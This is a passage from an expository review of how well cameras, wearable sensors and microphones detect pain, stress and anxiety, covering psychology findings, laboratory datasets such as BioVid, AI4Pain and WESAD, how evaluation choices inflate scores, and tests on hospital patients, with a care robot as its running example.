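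Smaller experiments have found less evidence that faces show feelings. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, participants watched films chosen to surprise, amuse, disgust or sadden them. Their ratings of their own feelings significantly predicted only 3 of the 20 facial movements analysed: raising the inner brows, tightening the eyelids and raising the upper lip. Each film had at most 29 viewers, so the experiment could easily have missed weaker links.

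People come much closer to the textbook faces when they pose on request. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which students from seven countries, including Gabon, India and Japan, made the faces they thought they used for various emotions. The poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the textbook faces moderately or strongly. So people agree fairly well about what a frightened face looks like, though frightened people seldom make it. Software trained on posed photographs would learn what people believe emotional faces look like.

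Even professional actors only partly reproduce the stereotypical expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the same faces differently once they knew the scenario, which a camera recording only the face would not capture.

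People also differ in how they read faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. The results fit the idea that people learn from their culture what a face means. This is a problem for detectors whose ground truth comes from observers, because the observers' labels may reflect how their own culture reads faces.

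Almost none of this research is about distress specifically. Barrett and colleagues report that a database search for "facial expression" together with the six classic emotions returned more than 700 entries, while a similar search with distress, shame, guilt and four other states returned fewer than 70.

### The facial pattern of pain

Pain isn't one of Ekman's six emotions, but its facial expression seems to be more consistent than those of most of the six. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang describe a "universal facial expression" of pain, meaning that different painful stimuli activate a consistent set of action units. The pain score introduced earlier uses action units 4 (brow), 6 and 7 (around the eyes), 9 and 10 (nose and upper lip) and 43 (closed eyes).

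A chart of posed expressions that Barrett and colleagues reproduce adds a raised chin (17) and lips that are puckered, tightened and pressed together (18, 23 and 24). They include the chart to criticise researchers' habit of presenting a single face as the expression of each state, but it is still useful for checking how specific the pain score is. The table below gives the score each posed face would get if every listed movement had a strength of 3 out of 5 (closed eyes count as 1).

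| Posed expression | Movements that count towards the pain score | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Lowered brow, raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, wrinkled nose, closed eyes | 10 |
| Fear | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids | 6 |
| Sadness | Lowered brow, raised cheeks | 6 |
| Confusion | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids | 6 |
| Disgust | Tightened eyelids, wrinkled nose | 6 |
| Anger | Lowered brow | 3 |
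| Happiness | Raised cheeks and tightened eyelids | 3 |
| Surprise | None | 0 |

Pain scores well above the other expressions when all are posed with equal intensity, but in real life a mild grimace of pain will often score lower than a strong frown of confusion. A robot with a threshold of 5 would mistake a puzzled patient for one in pain, and at 9 it would miss anyone whose pain showed only in the brow and eyes. Fear is also a form of distress, so a robot that mistakes it for pain may still be right to stop, but it would be wrong to stop because a patient disliked the smell of her food.

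A consistent pattern is also weak evidence of how often people in pain display it. Grimaces could all look alike even if many patients with hip pain kept a straight face. A detector can look for the pattern, but establishing how many people it must miss requires counting those in pain whose faces stay still.

Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang cite several studies in which the faces of cognitively impaired people showed pain as clearly as those of healthy people, or more clearly, possibly because these patients have less control over their facial muscles. But some studies of dementia have found unusually still faces and others unusually active ones, and Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang see no consensus. Still, pain may be no harder to read in the patients who most need a detector than in the healthy volunteers on whom engineers usually test it.

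### Pulse, sweat and the search for bodily fingerprints

Most people find it harder to control their pulse than their facial expression, so bodily signals might seem more trustworthy. According to the basic-emotion tradition, each emotion should also have a distinctive pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* by pooling 202 laboratory studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness in adults without clinical conditions. The average response rose for about 59% of the bodily measures, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

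Reactions also varied a great deal within each emotion. Among the fear experiments that Siegel and colleagues list, one by Muth and colleagues lowered heart rate (an effect of −0.24, where 0 is no change) and one by Pauls and Stemmler raised it sharply (0.97). Differences in method, such as using films or imagined scenes, explained little of the variation. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of fingerprints, that laboratory methods are often too weak to bring out the real pattern. But research ethics rules prevent researchers from inducing extreme fear, so the pooled studies can't settle what it does.

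A robot would only need to tell unpleasant states from pleasant ones, not fear from anger. Siegel and colleagues left that broader contrast to a separate analysis, but happiness was one of the five emotions they studied, and the bodily measures didn't clearly distinguish it from the others.

The critics' explanation is that the heart and sweat glands respond to what the body is doing or preparing to do. Somebody who shouts in anger needs more blood in the muscles than somebody who freezes, so the two have different pulses despite having the same emotion. This also explains why several harmless conditions look like fear to a wristband:

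- Exercise speeds up the heart because working muscles need oxygen, and it makes people sweat because they produce heat.
- A hot room raises the skin's conductance because the body sweats to cool itself.
- Caffeine stimulates the same branch of the nervous system that prepares the body for danger.
- Excitement prepares the body for action much as fear does, though the person is enjoying it.

Visible signs can also have more than one meaning. Urakami and Seaborn (2022) note in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction* that heavy breathing can mean panic or a recent workout, and that a flushed face can mean embarrassment, anger or happiness.

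Additional sensors can help with some of these cases. A motion sensor can show that the wearer has just climbed the stairs, and a thermometer that the ward is at 29 degrees. Excitement is harder to identify, because no instrument measures whether a person wants the experience to continue. A patient whose heart races during her first walk since an operation may be terrified or delighted, and the robot beside her should stop only if she is terrified.

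### Cries and groans

Pain also changes the voice. Nadipineni, Sirithunge and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory—Tactile Congruence for Synthesis of Adaptive Pain Expressions in RoboPatients*, summarise earlier work which found that infants' cries become louder, longer and more irregular as pain increases, with larger swings in pitch. They also cite a link between prosody and adults' own ratings of their pain. Prosody would be useful to a machine because it doesn't depend on what a patient says. But Nadipineni and colleagues note that studies of pain sounds in adults are scarce, and that the sounds differ with the situation. A person who touches a hot pan makes a different noise from a patient whose doctor presses on a sore abdomen.

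Some of the most detailed findings come from simulated pain. In one study that Nadipineni and colleagues describe, trained actors simulated different levels of pain. As the level increased, their voices became louder and covered a wider range of pitch, more of the sound had an irregular acoustic structure, and listeners rated the pain as worse.

Nadipineni and colleagues' own experiment used a robot patient that medical students might practise on. Twenty people pressed on its silicone abdomen, heard a recorded cry and rated whether the sound suited the force. Across 7,680 trials, the researchers varied the force, the recording, its pitch and its loudness. Pitch and loudness both affected the ratings, pitch more strongly. The results could help someone build a convincing robot patient. A detector, however, has to infer a real patient's pain from her voice, and this experiment can't show how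 to do that because its patient was a robot.

Sound has one practical advantage over video, since a microphone can pick up a groan when a blanket or the robot's arm hides the face. But silence is no better evidence than a calm face that a patient is comfortable, and a patient with a breathing tube can't cry out at all.

### Faked and hidden distress

People can produce signs of distress on purpose, as the actors' success with listeners suggests, and they can also suppress them. This is a problem for any supposedly involuntary signal. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which people deliberately made Duchenne smiles when they weren't happy, although this smile was thought to show sincerity.

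It may be possible to tell faked expressions from real ones. Barrett and colleagues mention evidence that separate brain circuits control deliberate and involuntary facial movements, so a faked grimace might differ subtly from a real one. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang write that real feelings can show unintentionally as brief, faint micro-expressions. They also describe electrodes that can detect muscle contractions too slight to see, though wearing these on the face all day would be a burden for patients. Even a perfect test of whether a grimace was deliberate would not show whether the person was in pain, because people in real pain also grimace on purpose to make sure somebody notices.

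The two kinds of control cause different errors. Suppose the woman in the sling hides her pain because she doesn't want to be a nuisance. A camera would miss it, and she wouldn't press a stop button either. This undermines the main attraction of implicit signals, that they might reveal what people won't report, because the pain she has decided not to mention may also be the pain most likely to stay off her face.

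Suppose she has noticed that the robot stops whenever she screws up her eyes, and she does it because she wants to get down. This is a false alarm if the system is scored on detecting her pain, but it is arguably a success as oversight, since she wanted the robot to stop and it did. The camera then works as a stop button, but a less reliable one, because bright sunlight can also make her screw up her eyes.

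Such learning seems likely in any machine that people use every day. Nadipineni and colleagues report that when robots recognise signs of pain and respond with apparent empathy, people often adjust their own signals to make them easier to read. A detector tested on volunteers who had no reason to adjust their expressions could therefore behave differently once its users know what it does. Clearer expressions might help the detector, but designers could no longer treat the face as a separate check on what a person reports, because a person's decision to complain or keep quiet would affect both.

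## Laboratory detection of induced pain, stress and anxiety

Researchers avoid some of these complications in the laboratory by causing the distress themselves. When they heat a volunteer's arm, they know when the pain should begin and roughly how strong it should be, and the volunteer has little reason to fake or hide it.

These studies use much the same method. Researchers expose a volunteer to heat or an electric current, or set a stressful task, while cameras and sensors record the response. They cut the recording into short windows and label each one, usually with the stimulus or task at that moment. They then train a classifier (software that sorts examples into categories) on some of the windows to predict each window's label, and test it on the rest.

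### One trial, from heat to prediction

The BioVid Heat Pain Database contains recordings of 87 healthy adults aged 20 to 65. Before recording, the researchers found the temperature at which each person first felt pain and the highest temperature they could tolerate. These two temperatures became the mildest and strongest of four pain levels, and no level exceeded 50.5 °C. Each volunteer received every level 20 times in random order, mixed with 20 periods at a harmless 32 °C.

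Suppose one volunteer's limit is 49 °C. In one of her strongest trials, a heated plate on her right arm warms from 32 to 49 degrees, stays there for four seconds and cools again. Gkikas, Fernandez Rojas and Tsiknakis (2025), in *PainFormer*, describe a pain-recognition system of the same name that would process the recording from her skin sensor as follows:

1. The software keeps 5.5 seconds of the recording, starting one second after the plate reaches its target. The label is "very severe pain".
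2. The sensor takes 512 readings a second, so the window holds 2,816 of them. The software draws them as a line graph, 224 pixels wide and 224 high.
3. PainFormer reduces the picture to 160 numbers. It is a neural network that had already trained on 10.9 million samples, mostly pictures of faces but also recordings of brains, muscles and hearts.
4. A second network turns the 160 numbers into an answer, either "no pain" or "strongest pain". Here "strongest pain" would count as correct, whatever the volunteer felt.

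The second network was trained on data from the other 86 volunteers, without any from this one. Gkikas and colleagues repeated the training 87 times, leaving out a different person each time. This leave-one-subject-out test is the most common kind of cross-subject test in the field. Each person contributes 20 windows of the strongest pain and 20 of no pain, so the test yields 3,480 predictions to score.

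The window closes 6.5 seconds after the plate reaches its target temperature, about 2.5 seconds after the heat goes off. Accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show that the system could have stopped the plate in time to spare the volunteer any pain, though shorter windows might work too.

### Four datasets

A few public datasets supply much of the evidence, because recording dozens of people in pain is slow and expensive.

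| Dataset | People | Source of distress | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid | 87 healthy adults | Heat on the arm, 80 painful stimuli each | No pain and four levels of heat |
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 people with shoulder pain | Moving the shoulder | A facial pain score for every video frame, plus ratings by patients and observers |
| AI4Pain | 65 healthy volunteers | Electric current through the skin of the forearm and hand, 24 painful stimuli each | No, low and high pain |
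| WESAD | 15 adults | A speech and mental arithmetic | Neutral, stress and amusement |

Unlike participants in the other datasets, those in UNBC-McMaster already had shoulder pain. Trained coders scored each of the 48,398 frames in its 200 videos on a 16-point scale that sums brow, eye, nose and lip movements. About 83% of the frames score zero, so software that always answered "zero" would be right that often. This scale also measures only the grimace, so if a patient kept a straight face while her shoulder hurt, a detector trained on the scores would learn to label her as comfortable.

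In AI4Pain, "low pain" is the weakest current a volunteer found painful, and "high pain" is the strongest the volunteer could bear. Each volunteer received 12 ten-second bursts at each level. The researchers run a yearly competition with the data. Entrants train their software on data from 41 volunteers and tune it on data from another 12, and the organisers keep the labels for the remaining 12 secret for the final test.

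### Which signals work best

Gkikas and colleagues tested PainFormer on most of the usual signals. The BioVid column below shows its accuracy at distinguishing the strongest heat from no heat (chance is 50%), and the AI4Pain column shows its accuracy at distinguishing three pain levels on the hidden test set (chance is 33%).

| Signal | BioVid, two levels | AI4Pain, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the face | 76.6% | 53.7% |
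| Electrical activity of the heart | 75.5% | – |
| Electrical activity of muscles | 72.8% | – |
| Electrodermal activity | 89.0% | – |
| Blood flow in the front of the brain | – | 52.6% |
| Video and electrodermal activity | 89.1% | – |
| Video and brain blood flow | – | 55.7% |

In this experiment, sweat was clearly the best signal of heat pain. Adding video of the face raised accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, or about three more correct answers out of 3,480. A camera might still be useful when a sensor slips off.

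Gkikas and colleagues list a rival video system that did much better, with 88.1% accuracy. It estimated heart rate from the video and combined this with facial information. The next best video system reached 78.9%, and the estimated heart rate alone reached only 65%, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In an experiment with 40 volunteers from another heat-pain project, SenseEmotion, a system that used only video of faces reached just 66–68%, apparently because some volunteers showed little visible reaction, as expected from the psychological studies.

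The AI4Pain results are less consistent about which signal is best. *The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2025*, by Raul Fernandez-Rojas and colleagues, found that a simple classifier using one signal at a time did better with the pulse in the skin's blood vessels than with electrodermal activity. Combining signals improved results on the test set. *Multimodal BVP and Respiration for Automated Pain Recognition with Hankel-FCN*, by Becchetti, Khan and colleagues (2026), reported scores of 58% with the pulse, 53% with breathing and 67% with both. This gain was much larger than the gain from adding video to electrodermal activity in BioVid, perhaps because neither pulse nor breathing was very informative alone.

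In the AI4Pain Grand Challenge (2025), which attracted 32 teams, a team from the University of Zaragoza had the best result on the secret test set, 70.11%, and the runner-up scored 62.93%. Becchetti and colleagues' 67% isn't comparable with these scores, because they tested on all 65 people in turn. Newer systems aren't always better. *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities* (Gkikas, Khan and colleagues, July 2026) reported 44.8% from video with one version of a new design, on the 12 people set aside for tuning. PainFormer had scored 51.4% on the same people. The new design did better with brain blood flow, at 49.3% against PainFormer's 44.4%.

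### Detecting pain and grading it

The easiest comparison in BioVid is between the strongest heat and none. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment*, also tested harder ones, using skin and heart signals. Their system distinguished the strongest heat from none with 86% accuracy, and the three milder levels from none with 76%, 67% and 61% accuracy, falling as the heat decreased. When it had to choose among all five levels, including no heat, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The highest five-level accuracy they list from earlier work is 39%.

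In the earlier example, a robot with one harmful action in ten should obey a detector only if it fires at least 1.8 times as often for harmful actions as for harmless ones. By these figures, if misses and false alarms are equally likely, the detector of the strongest pain fires about six times as often when there is pain (86% against 14%). The detector of the mildest pain fires only about 1.6 times as often (61% against 39%), so the robot should ignore it. A detector that responds only to pain near the limit of what someone can bear would be a poor guide to gentle handling, though missing the mildest level may matter little, since it is heat that a person has only just begun to call painful.

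Accuracy also varies a lot between people. The standard deviation around the 86% average is 13.5 points, so the system would be right about 72% of the time for someone one standard deviation below the average. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person contributes only 40 windows, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of five or six points.

Hihn and colleagues adjusted their system to each new volunteer by giving it a few of that person's labelled windows before testing it on the others. Accuracy on five levels rose from 35% to 40%, but accuracy at telling the strongest heat from none barely improved (85.75% to 86.25%). The system got better at recognising the three middle levels and worse at recognising no pain, which is a poor result for an alarm that will mostly monitor people who are comfortable. A nurse could collect the labelled windows from a patient who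 can say how much something hurts, but for a patient with advanced dementia somebody would have to guess the labels.

### Stress tasks and the voice

Stress experiments use a task instead of heat. A common one is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers give a speech to a panel that is supposedly judging them and then do mental arithmetic. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* lists several alternatives, including holding a hand in ice water and playing a video game about escaping from the inmates of an abandoned asylum.

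To build the WESAD dataset, Philip Schmidt and colleagues induced stress in volunteers with a speech and arithmetic. In 2018 they reported 93% accuracy at telling stress from no stress, and another team later matched this accuracy using electrodermal activity alone. The volunteers filled in questionnaires about how they felt, but the labels came from the task, so someone who enjoys public speaking is labeled as stressed throughout the speech.

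*Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* adds a dataset that includes physical exercise, the most obvious source of error for a wristband. Its classifier distinguished stress from rest with 89% accuracy, and with 82% accuracy when it also had to recognise exercise as a third category. The drop is encouragingly small, since three categories are harder to distinguish than two. However, the volunteers exercised and faced stress in separate phases, so the study did not test whether the classifier can detect stress during physical exertion, such as when a nurse hurries to an emergency.

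None of these tasks isolates anxiety. A volunteer who dreads the speech may well be anxious, but anxiety that persists without a threat has no start or end time for researchers to use as labels.

Voice is hard to test fairly. If volunteers talk only during the stressful part, software can score well just by detecting speech, so the experiment also needs calm speech from the same people. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* gives only one voice result, and it is weak. Hafiy Hilmy and colleagues (2021) put people through virtual interviews, which cause stress because the speaker feels judged, and their classifier identified the stress from voice with 61% accuracy. If stressed and calm speech were equally common in the test, that is about as accurate as detecting BioVid's mildest heat.

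A public-speaking experiment by Arsalan and Majid, also from 2021, did far better with other signals. Its classifier reached 96% using brain waves, skin conductance and pulse. Without brain waves, which few people would want recorded all day, it reached 86%. The two experiments also differed in their volunteers and tasks, so the use of voice may explain only part of the gap. Even so, these results give designers little reason to rely on a microphone alone to detect stress.

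### How the test split changes the score

The choice of test windows can matter more than the choice of sensor. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) showed this by testing the same kind of neural network on WESAD in two ways. The network labelled one-second windows as neutral, stress or amusement. The first test used only people who were absent from the training data. In the second, every person supplied windows for both training and testing, but no window appeared in both.

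| Signal | Accuracy on new people | Accuracy with the same people in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity of the heart | 83.00% | 99.94% |
| Electrodermal activity | 75.30% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69.00% | 99.95% |
| Electrical activity of muscles | 60.67% | 99.91% |
| Body temperature | 55.00% | 99.93% |
| Movement (three directions) | 75.00–80.00% | 99.73–99.86% |

The problem is clearest with body temperature. When the network used it to detect stress in new people, it correctly identified an average of 34% of the windows in each category, which is what guessing would achieve. Overall accuracy was higher, at 55%, presumably because one category is more common than the others. With the other split, the network was almost never wrong.

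Suppose, as a simplified example, that Anna's skin is at 33.1 degrees at rest and 33.9 during her speech, while Ben's is at 34.6 at rest and 34.2 during his. Anna warms up under stress and Ben cools down, so neither change identifies stress in both of them, let alone in a third person. But a network trained on data from both can memorise the four temperatures. It will then classify another second of Anna's speech at 33.9 degrees as stress, without having learned a pattern that identifies stress in other people.

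A network can legitimately learn patterns specific to one person, since a wristband that somebody wears for years should adapt to its owner's habits. But WESAD recorded each person in only one session, and neighbouring seconds could be split between the training and test sets. As Oliver and Dakshit point out, the network may have learned patterns specific to the session as much as those specific to the person. A 99.9% score therefore doesn't show that the wristband would work for the same owner on another day, when she has slept badly or is wearing a thicker jumper.

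The movement results suggest another shortcut. A motion sensor can't measure stress, but the network did about as well on new people with movement data as with electrodermal activity. People presumably move or hold themselves differently when giving a speech, and the network could have used those differences to recognise the speech task. A cross-subject test would still count this as correct, because the stress labels were assigned by task.

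Tuning can also inflate a score, even when the training and test data come from different people. Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis (2025), in *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition*, entered the 2025 AI4Pain competition with a system that used only electrodermal activity. They tried dozens of versions on the 12 people set aside for tuning, and the best one scored 82.03%. Their system scored 55.17% on the 12 people in the secret test set.

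Picking the highest of many scores favours versions that happen to suit those 12 people. This probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point drop, because the organisers' simple classifier, which had no such tuning, also fell from 45.6% to 38.5% on the same signal. The second group may have been harder to read. Anyone who had seen only the 82% would have badly overestimated the system.

Becchetti and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the settings for each held-out person using only data from the other 64. They caution about their labels, because they took half of the "no pain" windows from a minute of rest before the shocks began and half from breaks between shocks. A volunteer waiting for an experiment to start may breathe differently from one in the middle of it, even when neither is in pain. Some of the 67% may therefore come from recognising the stage of the experiment rather than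 pain.

### Brief, expected pain with a known cause

Even with a perfectly fair split, the results come from volunteers who agreed to the pain, knew that it was safe and expected it to end within seconds. The AI4Pain volunteers also had no chronic pain, psychiatric disorder or regular medication. The woman in the sling may have all three, and she doesn't know when the robot will put her down. Fear and uncertainty could make her distress easier to detect than a volunteer's, or her heart medication could hide it, and we can't tell which from experiments on healthy people who feel safe.

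The researchers also know what caused the pain, because they induced it with a heated plate or an electrode. The software receives a segment of recording that begins when the episode does, and it doesn't have to identify the cause. In a nursing home, it would have to find the start of the episode in hours of recording and then determine whether the robot was responsible.

The 2026 AI4Pain competition required entrants to sort time windows of skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen data into no pain, hand pain and arm pain (AI4Pain Grand Challenge, *Data and Protocol*, 2026). *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that was right 49.1% of the time on the secret test set, compared with 33% for guessing.

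Most of that modest success came from detecting whether pain was present at all. On the 12 people set aside for tuning, the system caught about 76% of the painful windows (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 78% of the others as not painful (its specificity). Kyprakis and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real, of 0.815. Because two-thirds of the windows were painful, a system that always answered "pain" would score 0.80. Sensitivity and specificity are fairer measures here, and they show that the detector had learned something.

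The system was much worse at locating pain. In painful windows, its F1 score for telling the arm from the hand was 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Kyprakis and colleagues suspect that this is near the limit for ten-second recordings, because the nerves that control sweating and the heart respond to pain in much the same way wherever it is. If so, a wristband might detect that the woman in the sling is in pain but couldn't show whether the cause is the strap on her arm or the arthritis in her hip.

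Distress is also about as common as calm in laboratory datasets. Half of the windows in the usual BioVid comparison are painful, as are two-thirds of those in AI4Pain. This balance is sensible for training a classifier, but it understates the share of alarms that would be false when distress is rare. Suppose PainFormer's 89% accuracy meant 89% sensitivity and 89% specificity. If distress occurred in one minute in 1,000, as in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

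The three-level systems would be worse still. Becchetti and colleagues' classifier misclassified 31% of the painless windows as low or high pain. At that rate, checking a comfortable patient every ten seconds would produce about 900 false alarms in an eight-hour day.

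## Tests on new people, new situations and hospital patients

A cross-subject test in the laboratory changes the person but keeps almost everything else the same, including the room, the sensors and the heated plate or arithmetic task. Outside the laboratory, a robot will meet strangers doing things that nobody recorded during training, and some of them will be ill.

### Anxiety across activities and countries

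*Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (Sahu, Gupta and Lone, 2025) tested changes of situation and changes of people separately. Of the 111 students recruited at an Indian research institute, 102 provided complete data. The students took part in groups of three strangers. Each gave an impromptu speech of two and a half minutes, joined a six-minute group discussion and had a three-minute interview, while electrodes on the chest and fingers recorded heart activity and skin conductance. After each activity, they answered five questions about how nervous, unhappy or scrutinised they had felt, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A total of 15 or more counted as anxious.

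These labels are harder to predict than those in most laboratory datasets. Two students could give the same kind of speech and get different labels, so software couldn't score well just by recognising that someone was giving a speech.

Sahu and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,348 models, using six kinds of classifier, 31 combinations of measurements and 18 pairings of training and test data. The table shows the best conventional model for each of the main pairings. The last row uses a second dataset, in which young adults in another country gave a three-minute speech. It averages the results of training on each country's data and testing on the other's.

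| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Speech, same people | 0.82 | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Speech | Discussion, same people | 0.62 | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| Speech | Interview, same people | 0.60 | 55.5% | 59.8% |
| Discussion | Speech, same people | 0.61 | 42.9% | 78.3% |
| Discussion | Interview, same people | 0.57 | 38.6% | 75.6% |
| Interview | Speech, same people | 0.65 | 52.7% | 71.0% |
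| Interview | Discussion, same people | 0.60 | 44.1% | 68.0% |
| Speech, one country | Speech, other country | 0.62 | 59.8% | 60.3% |

Sahu and colleagues summarize the results across activities as 0.59 to 0.62, though individual pairings vary slightly more. In the first row, the model flagged anxious students 2.7 times as often as calm ones. In the last row, the ratio is 1.5, almost exactly the same as in the earlier off-switch example, where the robot did better by ignoring the poor detector.

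The last row is also an average of two uneven results. The model trained on the Indian speeches detected only 45% of the anxious windows in the other country's data. The model trained on the other country's data detected 74% of the anxious windows in the Indian speeches, but it wrongly flagged 47% of the calm ones.

Even these scores overstate how well a model would do in practice, because each comes from whichever of more than a hundred models did best on the test data. A designer has to choose a model before seeing the test results. The combination of measurements that did best on average across the six changes of activity had a mean AUROC of 0.59 and detected 48% of the anxious windows.

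The score of 0.82 was probably too high, which would explain part of the fall, because the training and test windows came from the same people, as in the inflated WESAD results. Each student had one label for the whole speech, so a model could predict that label by recognising her heartbeat. This works less well when the activity changes, because many students changed category. About half were anxious during the speech, but only a quarter were during the discussion.

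That shift causes a second problem. A model trained on the discussion has few examples of anxious people, so it tends to predict "not anxious", which explains its low sensitivity elsewhere. A summary score can hide this failure. One of Sahu and colleagues' models was right about 71% of the time but detected only 8 of 196 anxious windows.

The sensors also differed between datasets. Sahu and colleagues used three datasets, and skin conductance in the Indian data looked different from that in the other two, one of which was WESAD. When they trained models on skin conductance data from the speeches and tested them on WESAD, the best model labelled every window calm.

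A mismatch between activities seems to matter less than one might expect. Pairing speech tasks from two countries gave a score of 0.62, while pairing different activities across datasets averaged 0.67. WESAD may have made some of the mixed pairings easier, because its labels come from the task and not from what people reported. Still, the result suggests that a supplier couldn't fix the problem just by training the software on the right activity.

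### A consumer watch in the laboratory

Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*. They fitted 35 students at Northeastern University with four devices at once, including an ordinary Garmin sports watch. The students rested for ten minutes and then went through three stressful tasks of four minutes each: counting backwards in sevens, hearing sudden loud noises and holding their hands in ice water.

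The first two columns below come from models Amin and colleagues trained on the other 34 students. The last column comes from a model the team built in earlier studies, using only data from rest and mental arithmetic. Each score is the median AUROC across students.

| Device and signals | Arithmetic | All three tasks | All three tasks, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin watch, heart | 0.961 | 0.73 | 0.748 |
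| Polar chest strap, heart | 0.954 | 0.73 | 0.729 |
| Empatica research wristband, heart and skin | 0.953 | 0.884 | 0.736 |
| Biopac laboratory system, heart and skin | 1.0 | 0.984 | 0.970 |

On mental arithmetic, the watch matched the chest strap and the research wristband. The older model did just as well with the watch's data (0.968), although its training data came from different people wearing different devices. So a stress detector can still work on new people and hardware if the task stays the same. The ranking of devices is less certain, because the laboratory system scored only 0.755 on arithmetic with heart data alone. That is far below the watch, and poor sensors are very unlikely to be the reason.

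The evidence on new situations is mixed. With all three tasks included, the watch's score fell to 0.73, and for a quarter of the students it was 0.51 or lower, which is about the same as guessing. The older model was not trained on loud noises or ice water, but it did no worse than the one that was. The score therefore probably fell because heart data alone doesn't separate these tasks well from rest, not because the tasks were unfamiliar.

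Adding skin conductance helped a great deal. With the laboratory system, the older model scored 0.970 on all three tasks, which is good evidence that a detector can work on new kinds of stress. However, the same model scored only 0.736 with the Empatica wristband, even though its skin conductance training data came from that type of device. Amin and colleagues suspect that the wristband's data quality varies between studies.

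These scores are much higher than those of Sahu and colleagues partly because the question was easier. Amin and colleagues asked whether a student was doing a stressful task or sitting quietly, and used the timetable as the correct answer. Sahu and colleagues asked which of several people doing the same thing felt anxious. Software that detected only mental effort would do well on the first question but badly on the second. The nursing-home robot's task is closer to the second, because it needs to tell which of the people it lifts mind being lifted.

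### From heated arms to sore shoulders

Face-based pain detectors have similar difficulty when the cause of the pain changes. *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection* (Prajod, Huber and André, 2022) trained one neural network on the shoulder patients in UNBC-McMaster and another on the heat-pain volunteers in BioVid. Each network had to tell pain from no pain in still images, first of new people from its own dataset and then of people from the other.

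| Trained on | Accuracy on shoulder pain | Accuracy on heat pain |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder pain | 83% | 59% |
| Heat pain | 67% | 70% |

The heat-pain network's performance fell only slightly, but it was lower to begin with. The shoulder network's errors were mainly false alarms, and it flagged 72% of the painless images from the heat experiment. Prajod and colleagues found that it gave particular weight to closed eyes. These are a sign of pain among the shoulder patients, but an earlier team had noticed that many BioVid volunteers kept their eyes shut for most of the experiment, and some for all of it. A robot that used this network to detect pain might therefore stop whenever a patient fell asleep.

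The figures are rough, because the shoulder test used only four people. They are probably also too high for heat pain, because Prajod and colleagues left out 20 volunteers whose faces didn't visibly react. These systems seem to have more trouble with a new kind of pain than with a new face. Prajod and colleagues cite work by Othman and colleagues, whose models transferred well between BioVid and another heat-pain dataset.

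Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test outside the laboratory. Their system, described in *Deep Learning-Based Instance Appraisable Model (EDi Pain) for Pain Estimation*, estimates pain from videos of the face. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with the pain scores in the shoulder dataset. The correlation was 0.22 for 931 patients at National Taiwan University Hospital whom the team recruited for an emergency-department study. If pain and estimate both follow bell curves, the system would pick the patient in more pain from a random pair about 72% of the time in the shoulder dataset and 57% of the time in the hospital study.

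The average error in the hospital was 1.48 points. A system can achieve a small average error by giving everybody a middling score, which would be useless for deciding whom to help.

Some of the loss may occur before the software interprets the face. Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies in *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*. One study reported that OpenFace agreed with human coders on 90% of images taken under controlled conditions and 80% of everyday ones. The reviewers found that pain detectors often reached accuracies above 85–90%, but they warned of overfitting (learning quirks of the training data) and a shortage of real-world experiments.

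### Patients after surgery

Hospital recovery rooms are a good place to test a pain detector, because many patients are in pain and most can soon rate it. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, pointed a webcam at 50 patients in a recovery room in Babol, Iran. The software took about five seconds to learn each patient's resting face and then scored pain from 0 to 10. A physician who couldn't see the scores asked the patients for their own ratings five times in half an hour.

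Over the 250 comparisons, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the patients' ratings. That is far better than EDi Pain's result, but much of the correlation may reflect the passage of time, because the patients' average rating fell steadily from 6.1 after one minute to 2.8 after thirty. Going by the published averages and spreads, simply predicting that minute's average rating for every patient would have given a correlation of about 0.70. The same figures imply that the camera did add information, because the scores also correlated with ratings among patients at the same minute, though more weakly than 0.74.

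Tarkhan and colleagues also sorted pain into four levels and reported an overall accuracy of 78.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Overall accuracy should be the average of the sensitivities for the four levels, weighted by how common each level is. Most ratings must have been mild or moderate, and sensitivity for those levels was about 70%. For severe pain, rated 7 or more, sensitivity was 44%, so the software missed more than half of the cases that most needed attention.

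The software also assigned each face one of seven emotion labels, such as sad or neutral, and got 56% of them right. To judge a figure like this, one needs to know how often the labels would match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

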